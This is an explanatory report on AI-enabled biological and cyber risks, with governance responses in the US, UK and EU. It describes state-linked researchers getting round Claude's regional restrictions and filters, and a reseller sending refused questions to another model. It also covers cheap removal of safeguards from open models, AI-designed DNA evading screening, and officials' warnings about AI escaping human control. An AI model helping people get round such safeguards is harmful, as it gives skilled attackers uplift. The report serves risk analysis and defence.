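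| Work | Possible benefit | Reason for concern | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research on making a virus spread and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The work was to take place at a military institute | Filters blocked the application; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| Planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic | The work could produce a more dangerous virus | Mostly clerical help, from weaker models |
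| Grant application for research on how a family of viruses evades immunity | Understanding how to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help to strengthen one | A complete draft in about an hour |
| A catalogue of natural toxins and a system for redesigning them | Painkillers and other drugs | It could also suggest harmful compounds | Help that the filters mostly did not block |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Medical uses | The user asked for vague descriptions in progress reports | Help that the filters mostly did not block |

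Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm. All of them used Claude from places where the company does not offer it, by disguising their location or going through resellers. In the first case, the operator of a reselling service regained access within days of a ban, and sent another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse. In the second, the filters on Anthropic's stronger models left the researcher with weaker ones, so the company thinks Claude's help was limited.

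Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents as fact what Anthropic says it could not determine. By contrast, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments are basic biology, according to the Greek site Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. To learn how a virus causes disease or how to treat it, researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature.

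It is hard to judge a scientist's intent from the research alone. A scientist who wants to know which changes would make a virus more dangerous may be trying to spot them early or to create them, and the first stages of the work can be the same. Even the scientist may not know what the work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A user who openly states a wish to do harm would be easy to detect, but Anthropic thinks such users are usually unsophisticated.

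Hostile users are also rare, so a filter that is very accurate by most standards can still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 10,000 scientists ask an AI system about a sensitive subject and one of them is hostile. A filter that catches 90% of hostile users and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100 innocent people, and probably the hostile one. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a real threat.

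Evading Anthropic's restrictions is weak evidence of bad intent, because an innocent scientist in a country without access to Claude would also have to evade them to use it. The military institute and the deliberately vague reports are more worrying, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's interpretation of the cases because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the people involved. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

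### AI as an amplifier of expertise

Lentzos thinks that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise instead of removing the need for it. According to Digi24, experts see this as the more immediate risk, because an organisation with laboratories and trained staff already has most of what a beginner lacks. This kind of amplification lets skilled people do more but hardly changes the number of people able to act.

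A small improvement for experts can matter more than a large one for beginners. Suppose 1,000 beginners each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of making a dangerous weapon, and five expert teams each have a 1-in-50 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 for the beginners and 0.1 for the experts. If AI doubled the beginners' chances, it would add 0.01 expected successes, but if it raised the experts' chances by only a fifth, it would add 0.02. These numbers are invented, and the result would change if expert teams were much rarer or did not want to use such a weapon.

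There is less evidence about experts than about beginners, and none of it is comparable to the laboratory trial. Anthropic's cases show what skilled people asked for and sometimes what they got, but not what they would have achieved without Claude. Getting a complete grant application in an hour saves a scientist a few weeks of writing, but the experiments would take far longer. Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for dual-use work and routinely get around its controls, not as evidence that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer.

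The two kinds of attacker also call for different defences. RAND (2026) recommends nine overlapping measures because it considers no single one enough. Cutting off information and key materials may stop a lone individual with little expertise. A well-funded group or a state can often work around such barriers, so RAND relies more on making attacks expensive and increasing the chance that attackers are caught.

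### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its capability thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its safeguards are mainly meant to stop beginners from recreating them. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, a model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

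CB-2 is much harder to reach than CB-1. *CB Threat Models* explains that gathering and combining published knowledge may be enough for CB-1, but a model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to reach CB-2. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk in the CB-1 category "very low but not negligible". It concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, partly because the model was poor at judging how complicated an experiment needed to be.

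Anthropic's later findings are less reassuring. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which also requires the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes. A model below that threshold could still save an expert team months of work on a known weapon.

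By September, Anthropic was saying that its 2025 models had clearly tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. It therefore released Fable 5 with filters that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, again taking precautions against a risk it could not rule out.

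Filters suit CB-1 better than CB-2 because a company can block questions about known weapons but can't list weapons that don't exist yet. Research on a new compound may also lead to a medicine. For these reasons, the filters let most of the work in the two toxin projects through. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to vetted users, with enough record-keeping to detect misuse. With vetting, a company judges people and institutions instead of individual questions, which should help when harmful and legitimate research look alike. But vetting would also shut out legitimate scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve, and some of them would probably turn to resellers or less restricted models.

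## AI tools that design biological sequences

A biological design tool could give an attacker a design that no expert had thought of, whereas a chatbot could help mainly by giving advice. Developers train these tools on biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, to produce predictions or new sequences. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shape a protein will fold into. Drug researchers use such predictions to look for molecules that fit the protein.

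A genetic sequence is of little use to a beginner. The user has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer is plausible, have the sequence made and test whether it works. People who already have training and a laboratory therefore gain the most.

On a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, distinguished three dangers. AI may help someone acquire a biological weapon, get around the controls on materials, or create a weapon that does not exist in nature. Chatbots mostly raise the first danger and design tools the third. Design tools are therefore worrying mainly because a skilled group could use them to carry out a worse attack, and less because they could enable more people to attack. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead thinks these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

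AI agents may weaken the distinction between beginners and experts, because a person could describe a goal in plain English and leave the specialised tool to the agent. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, pays particular attention to this combination. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't offer this ability to the general public in its most capable model. The result is evidence that Claude can design such proteins, but not that a beginner could use it to do so.

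### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for simple viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 of these genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. A genome works only if all its parts work together, so designing one is harder than designing a single protein. Doctors hope to use viruses of this kind to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

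The 16 viruses infect bacteria, not humans, and belong to a simple and well-studied kind, so the experiment does not show that anyone can design a virus dangerous to people. About 95% of the designs failed, which mattered little because researchers can quickly see whether a virus has killed a dish of bacteria. A virus that caused a pandemic would have to overcome the human immune system and spread from person to person, and nobody can test hundreds of designs for that in a dish. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that biological AI models were limited in their ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. The developers had also left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, so the experiment is little evidence either way about a model trained on them.

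*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI already beats experts at some design tasks, in ways that also help moderately skilled people. But it argues that AI can't invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one. On this view, the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes. That is only mildly reassuring, since natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people.

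### RAND's index of 57 tools

Most design tools have nothing to do with weapons, so governments need a way to tell which ones deserve attention. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built an index for this purpose. As Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains, the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the planning of experiments, and chose 57 of the most advanced for assessment. The criteria included how useful a tool's abilities would be for misuse, and how mature and available the tool was. The team combined its ratings into one score per tool. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the counts, which match Zakaria's percentages:

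| Rating | Tools | Share | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Follow-up, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Over 60% of the tools in the top group are open source, so people can download and modify them.

A Red rating means that a tool warrants closer examination, not that anyone could make a weapon with it. Nearly a quarter of the 57 assessed tools were rated Red, but the team deliberately chose advanced ones, so that share can't be generalized to all biological AI tools. The index doesn't establish the share among all tools, which would be about 1% if every tool outside the 57 were harmless.

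The assessment will also become outdated quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is therefore developing an observatory that will look for new tools continuously and help experts decide which to review first. It plans to publish summaries but share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments, presumably because a public list of the most worrying tools could help people who want to misuse them. Developers will get a calculator for rating their own tools, although RAND warns that a good result won't certify that a tool is safe.

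### Small tools that people can download

Rules for frontier AI often apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. California's SB 53 sets that threshold at 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a design tool trained with 10^22, a ten-thousandth of that amount, however dangerous the tool's output. Zakaria notes that many such tools need only modest computing power and openly available data, so restrictions on exporting advanced chips may not affect them either. A government could set a much lower threshold for biological tools, but size is a poor guide to danger, since a small tool built for one risky purpose may be more dangerous than a large one that studies crops.

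Restricting access is also difficult because the maker of a downloaded tool can't refuse a request, suspend an account or add a filter later, as a company that runs its own chatbot can. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

The developers are also spread across many countries, so no single government could regulate them all. The 1,131 tools in RAND's search came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists came from 24. Restrictions can still help with unreleased tools and with the data developers would need to build the next generation.

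### The four layers of RAND's strategy

RAND's August 2026 strategy, with its nine overlapping measures, concentrates on attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts the confirmed deaths from that pandemic at about 7 million, so the strategy is about events that might kill 70 million people. RAND groups the measures roughly as follows:

| Layer | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
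| Access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; managed access to sensitive systems |
| Access to materials | 1 | Screening of both orders and customers |
| Detection | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs |
| Deterrence and response | 3 | Early warning; tracing an attack to its source; rapid control of outbreaks |

If each of the four layers stopped half of the attempts that reached it, one attempt in 16 would get past them all. But a state with its own scientists and laboratories might avoid the first two layers, and one in four of its attempts would then get through. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether the same attacker can defeat several of them.

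The first layer, managed access, means vetting users. Severance and colleagues point to a framework from NTI that combines levels of risk, tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. This layer is the hardest to apply to open models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found them comparable to frontier models, but removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She is unsure whether developers will ever be able to make safeguards that users cannot remove.

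### Screening DNA orders

Turning a digital sequence into a biological substance requires physical DNA or RNA. Laboratories commonly order it from specialist companies, which then have a chance to stop a dangerous design, whether it came from an AI model, a textbook or a human expert. The forecasters who estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic thought that compulsory screening of these orders, combined with safeguards on AI models, would remove most of the increase in risk they expected from AI.

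In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes how suppliers screen orders. The supplier compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, but it costs money and delays orders, and a rival that skips it may win the customer. Coverage also has to be nearly complete, because an attacker whom one company refuses can look for another that doesn't screen.

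The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. That screening checks whether a sequence resembles known threats, so it can miss one that looks different but does the same harm. The remedy is to screen for what a sequence does as well, but function is much harder to judge than resemblance. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that a US standard would make this change on 13 October 2026, and that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised.

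*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving suppliers more information by having design tools keep a signed record of how a user arrived at a sequence, in a form that reveals later tampering. The technology exists, but no institution is ready to run the system, few have the staff to review the records, and the work would burden some researchers more than others.

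### The American rules of November 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the government's 2024 screening framework within 90 days. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether the office had done so. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, more than a year late. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on reporting in *Science*, scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic genetic material, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers' identities and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

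Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make misuse harder. But they and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also see several gaps:

- The rules cover only federally funded researchers, although Esvelt hopes that suppliers will respond by screening everyone.
- They apply only in the United States.
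- They cover new benchtop machines, but not the many already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, without requiring it.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to do much of the work quickly, and Endy is not sure it will get the money.

The first gap seems the most serious, because a privately funded buyer may be someone nobody else is checking. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable for federally funded science and argues that Congress can extend it. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers.

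Compulsory screening has unusual support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The rules would apply to another industry and would put little burden on them, but suppliers such as Gammack's want the rules too. Suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that made their competitors bear the same expense. Their self-interest doesn't make the law a bad idea, though Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the dangers. She also thinks foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to sell to American customers, which would partly close the international gap without a treaty.

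### Detection, deterrence and response

Detection is meant to catch attackers who get past the first two layers. Someone's questions to an AI company and purchases from several suppliers may each look innocent, but together they may form a suspicious pattern that no single company can see. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports that RAND therefore wants a central system for sharing such signals. The system would also collect confidential information about many innocent scientists, so it would need firm limits on who could search it. It would miss a state programme that used only its own models and materials.

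RAND relies more on deterrence for such programmes. A government might abandon an attack if it expected others to trace the attack back to it, or if vaccines and hospitals could contain the outbreak before it achieved anything. Harvard's Belfer Center calls a similar approach "deterrence by resilience". Such deterrence depends on an attacker who weighs risks and benefits. A small group that wanted mass death and did not fear punishment would be much harder to deter, although a fast response would still save lives.

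Outbreak response also helps against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so people who dismiss the threat of AI-designed weapons can still support better hospitals and faster vaccines. Gronvall favours more spending on both because she sees DNA screening as only one tool among many. The researcher in War on the Rocks similarly considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the main defence.

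RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds in AI and biology "have not yet been crossed", so there may still be time, though no one knows how much.

### What restrictions could cost medicine

The tools and data that RAND wants to protect also help researchers find new drugs. Companies already keep much of their biological data to themselves, so Guerra worries more about open tools and data, many of them from universities. But biology advances in large part because tools and data are shared openly. A student can test a published model without asking permission, and a small laboratory can build on data it could not afford to collect.

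Guerra proposes restricting only the data and tools most relevant to misuse, while giving legitimate scientists access to them. Human genome data offers a precedent, because researchers can apply to use it under rules that protect privacy and security. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, since a genome database can record who has applied, whereas many design tools are already on thousands of computers. How well the system worked would depend largely on how long approval took and who qualified. A well-known university could probably handle the paperwork, but a clinic tracking an outbreak in a poor country might not be able to wait for approval.

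Delay would also hold back biodefence, which uses the same technology. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends that the United States invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. AI might detect an unusual cluster of illness sooner, or propose a vaccine for a new virus. The commission also wants officials to have access to advanced commercial models, and the government to share information on biological threats with developers, who can't build good safeguards without it.

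AI will probably speed up some parts of this defence much more than others. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on trials and production. A better design tool would have saved a few days at most, unless it had also produced a vaccine that was easier to test or manufacture.

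## How the United States, Britain and the European Union frame the risk

American, British and European officials all worry about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons, but they describe the danger differently, and the description affects who has to act. A government that fears losing a race will hesitate to burden its own companies. One that treats an AI model as a product with possible defects will ask the manufacturer for evidence that it is safe. In early December 2026 their positions were roughly these:

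| | US federal government | California and New York | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of danger | Adversaries with powerful AI; losing the race to develop it | Frontier models and careless developers | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals; increasingly AI itself | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Harms that count | Harm to national security | Mass casualties or very large property damage | Harm to national security; serious crime | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
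| Response to uncertainty | Voluntary testing | Published plans and reports of incidents | Government research and voluntary testing | Compulsory assessment and reduction of risk |
| Legal duties for frontier developers | Almost none | Mostly disclosure | None specific to frontier AI | Extensive, with large fines |

### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025, opens with a race for global dominance in AI, and on that view the greatest danger is that a rival wins. Testing frontier models for national security risks and investing in biosecurity are the last two items in the plan. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summed up the plan to Congress as three priorities, none of them about catastrophic risk. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, they were removing barriers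 to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

The White House's AI Action Plan does accept that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomes that passage. The administration responded to the uncertainty by assigning the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models in partnership with their developers, to investigate the risks. It also had a competitive reason to test, since American models are ahead and their dangerous abilities indicate what adversaries will soon have.

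The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls this testing important, but notes that most frontier systems are language models, whose biological risks differ from those of specialised biological models. A good programme for testing language models could therefore miss the biological design tools that worry RAND.

The plan covers fewer kinds of harm than earlier American policy did. It tells the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. It also encourages developers to publish model weights, because American open models could become a global standard. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers agrees that catching up with Chinese open models should be the current priority, but notes that a 2024 government report found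 too little evidence to rule out future restrictions on such models. The administration is encouraging releases that it could not reverse if its own tests later found something alarming.

The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points to familiar ideas from AI safety in the plan, but most are guidance or voluntary evaluations, which place no obligations on developers.

Jackson, the RAND researcher who recommends resilience, argues that a sprint is a poor model even for a country that cares only about winning, because the winner will be whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. In a hypothetical example, one country adopts advanced AI at once, gains 10 units a year and loses 4 to AI-related disruption. Another starts two years later and also gains 10 units a year, but loses only 1. After six years both have gained 36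 units, and from then on the slower country is ahead. This assumes that the first country can't use its two-year lead to keep the other out, which is what supporters of the race fear a rival would do.

### From the June order to the White House accord

The administration moved closer to oversight in 2026. On 5 May it announced that several leading developers had agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to advanced models before release. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order also includes classified tests for AI models and a clearinghouse for sharing information on AI and cybersecurity. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*,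 sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards a more "custodial" approach.

The requested period was 90 days in earlier drafts of the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The shorter period leaves operators of old control systems even less time to repair them.

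Trump's order only encourages developers to cooperate, whereas President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. PPC Land therefore goes a little too far when it calls the new order's logic identical to that of the review Trump had abolished, on the grounds that both let the government see powerful models before the public does. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but accused the administration of belatedly rebuilding what it had hastily dismantled, according to Newsday. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supported the order.

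Outsiders could not easily judge the arrangement because the government kept its framework for reviewing models confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked Trump to publish the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test for dangerous biological knowledge could itself be dangerous. But the government could publish which risks it looks for and what happens when a model fails, without revealing the test questions.

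On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Five days later, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment suggests that Trump still sees AI mainly as a matter of national security.

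Trump has refused to slow AI down. On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" it, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The accord is compatible with this position because the companies police themselves and the government restricts nothing. It is weakest when an auditor finds a serious danger and the company releases the model anyway. RAND's legal panel had doubted that the federal government would adopt strong rules, and so far it has not adopted them.

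### California and New York

State legislators have gone further. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. It covers only "material" risks but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, so the developer has to make the first judgement.

The law requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and California's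 attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar in its final form but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature first passed a stricter version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide how much unproven risk was unreasonable. Negotiations with the governor removed that ban, so the state will mainly check whether developers have disclosed what they know and do what they said they would do.

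The White House wants to replace such laws with a single national policy. The Action Plan tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees this as an attempt to discourage state regulation after Congress refused to suspend it for ten years. In March 2026 the administration proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). This proposal does not suspend SB 53. Some people in Congress want to address catastrophe directly. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, refers to weighing a model's expected benefits against its "catastrophic risks".

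### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States made a similar change a few months later, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

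The British change was partly one of emphasis, because the institute had already tested whether models could help people with hacking and biology. It has also continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems, a risk that involves no human enemy. But bias is no longer part of its work, so if an AI system unfairly refused loans to thousands of people, the institute would now treat the problem as outside its remit.

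British intelligence chiefs have since given loss of control over AI more prominence as a national security concern. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be reckless to ignore AI systems that might evade human control. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reports that he qualified this warning by presenting it as a risk for the years ahead and describing himself as, on the whole, an optimist about technology.

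On 13 October 2026 he was more specific. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports three kinds of claim, with different evidence behind them:

- AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyberattackers and defenders, and MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.
- AI had not yet changed the danger from biological weapons, but this was the misuse to which McCallum attached the greatest weight. He distinguished between unskilled attackers who obtain dangerous knowledge and AI that generates entirely new pathogens.
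- People had no experience of facing an actor cleverer than themselves, so the possibility deserved serious attention.

McCallum was clear about which danger had materialised and which had not, though many headlines were less clear than he was. He gave the most weight to something that hasn't happened, which is reasonable if he was thinking about severity as well as probability. But he gave no probability, and listeners couldn't check the secret intelligence he may have relied on. MI5 may improve on this with its newly announced AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will work with the AI Security Institute and is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

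Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, uses more exact language. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the agency's judgement that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology, at scale, across critical infrastructure. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means roughly 55–75%. In a few years, anyone will be able to check that forecast, unlike a warning about "catastrophic risks".

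### MI6, extinction and the missing law

Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in Doha on 5 December 2026 that the agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" linked to AI. Her examples, according to LBC's *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI*, were AI that speeds up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and attacks on infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the economy. She also spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs its own successor. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, described this as a theoretical benchmark. The published accounts of her speech give no evidence for her forecast that it is imminent.

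The warning about cryptography shows how quickly officials can describe a risk in stronger terms than the evidence supports. That week the US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies a significant threat to the systems that protect sensitive information. It later added that AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, because replacing cryptography takes years and it makes sense to start early. But someone who heard only the first might think their bank account was already exposed.

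Other British officials have gone further. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 2 December that he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026). Two days earlier, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for international safeguards to keep AI under human control. He hopes to reach a global agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

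Despite this language, no British statute requires a frontier developer to assess catastrophic risk or to let the AI Security Institute test a model, so the institute relies on companies' consent. The government's AI update in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights, which are largely outside the institute's remit.

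Metreweli argued that regulation will always lag behind AI, so people should develop an "adaptive moral framework" without waiting for legal compulsion. King Charles had offered something similar the day before, a set of principles that Nvidia and other companies had agreed to. She also wanted leading developers' promises to keep humans in charge "to be made concrete", and urged them to open their models to independent tests. Her argument about regulation is a good reason to start with voluntary measures, but not to rely on them alone. If a minister thinks extinction is possible, it is hard to see why testing should depend on the goodwill of the companies that make the models.

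### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain has put public money into countering the danger that worries McCallum most. In autumn 2026 it became the first country to set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to help develop medicines and vaccines and try to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports £100 million of government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will also work with the lab and plans to offer it access to its models. The lab is part of a £165 million national initiative, a figure that presumably covers only public money, since the lab alone could receive £300 million.

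This is a sensible response to uncertainty because much of the work, like other defences against outbreaks, would be useful even if the threat from AI turned out to be small. Government scientists would also learn about new models early, which is harder from outside.

The funding creates a conflict of interest, however. If OpenAI and Anthropic paid everything they have promised, they would supply two-thirds of the lab's money, and the lab may have to report that one of their models is dangerous. This matters more if ministers rely on the lab to judge whether a model is safe than if it mostly develops vaccines. The government could reduce the problem by letting the lab publish its findings without the companies' approval and by guaranteeing its budget if a company withdrew.

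### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union puts the duty on the developer. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The *International AI Safety Report* instead uses "systemic risk" for the effects of AI's spread through society.

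This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and covers some harms that do not kill anyone. It depends on whether the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would normally face the European rules on systemic risk but fall outside SB 53. Its developer could try to persuade the European Commission that the model is an exception.

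The words "specific to" fit awkwardly with amplification, because hacking and biological weapons existed long before these models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, largely settles the matter. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
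- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the code's test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the damage they could do. These are two of the main ways AI amplifies threats. An AI system that let existing criminals carry out ten times as many small attacks would meet this test less clearly, though the total damage might be just as large. The code also covers manipulation, which is its clearest contrast with the United States, where the Action Plan removed misinformation from federal guidance.

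The code refers to the precautionary principle, especially for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Companies must model each risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm in words or numbers, and define in advance what level of risk is acceptable. They must then leave a safety margin for the limits of their evidence and safeguards, and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Much still depends on the company, because it proposes the acceptable level itself.

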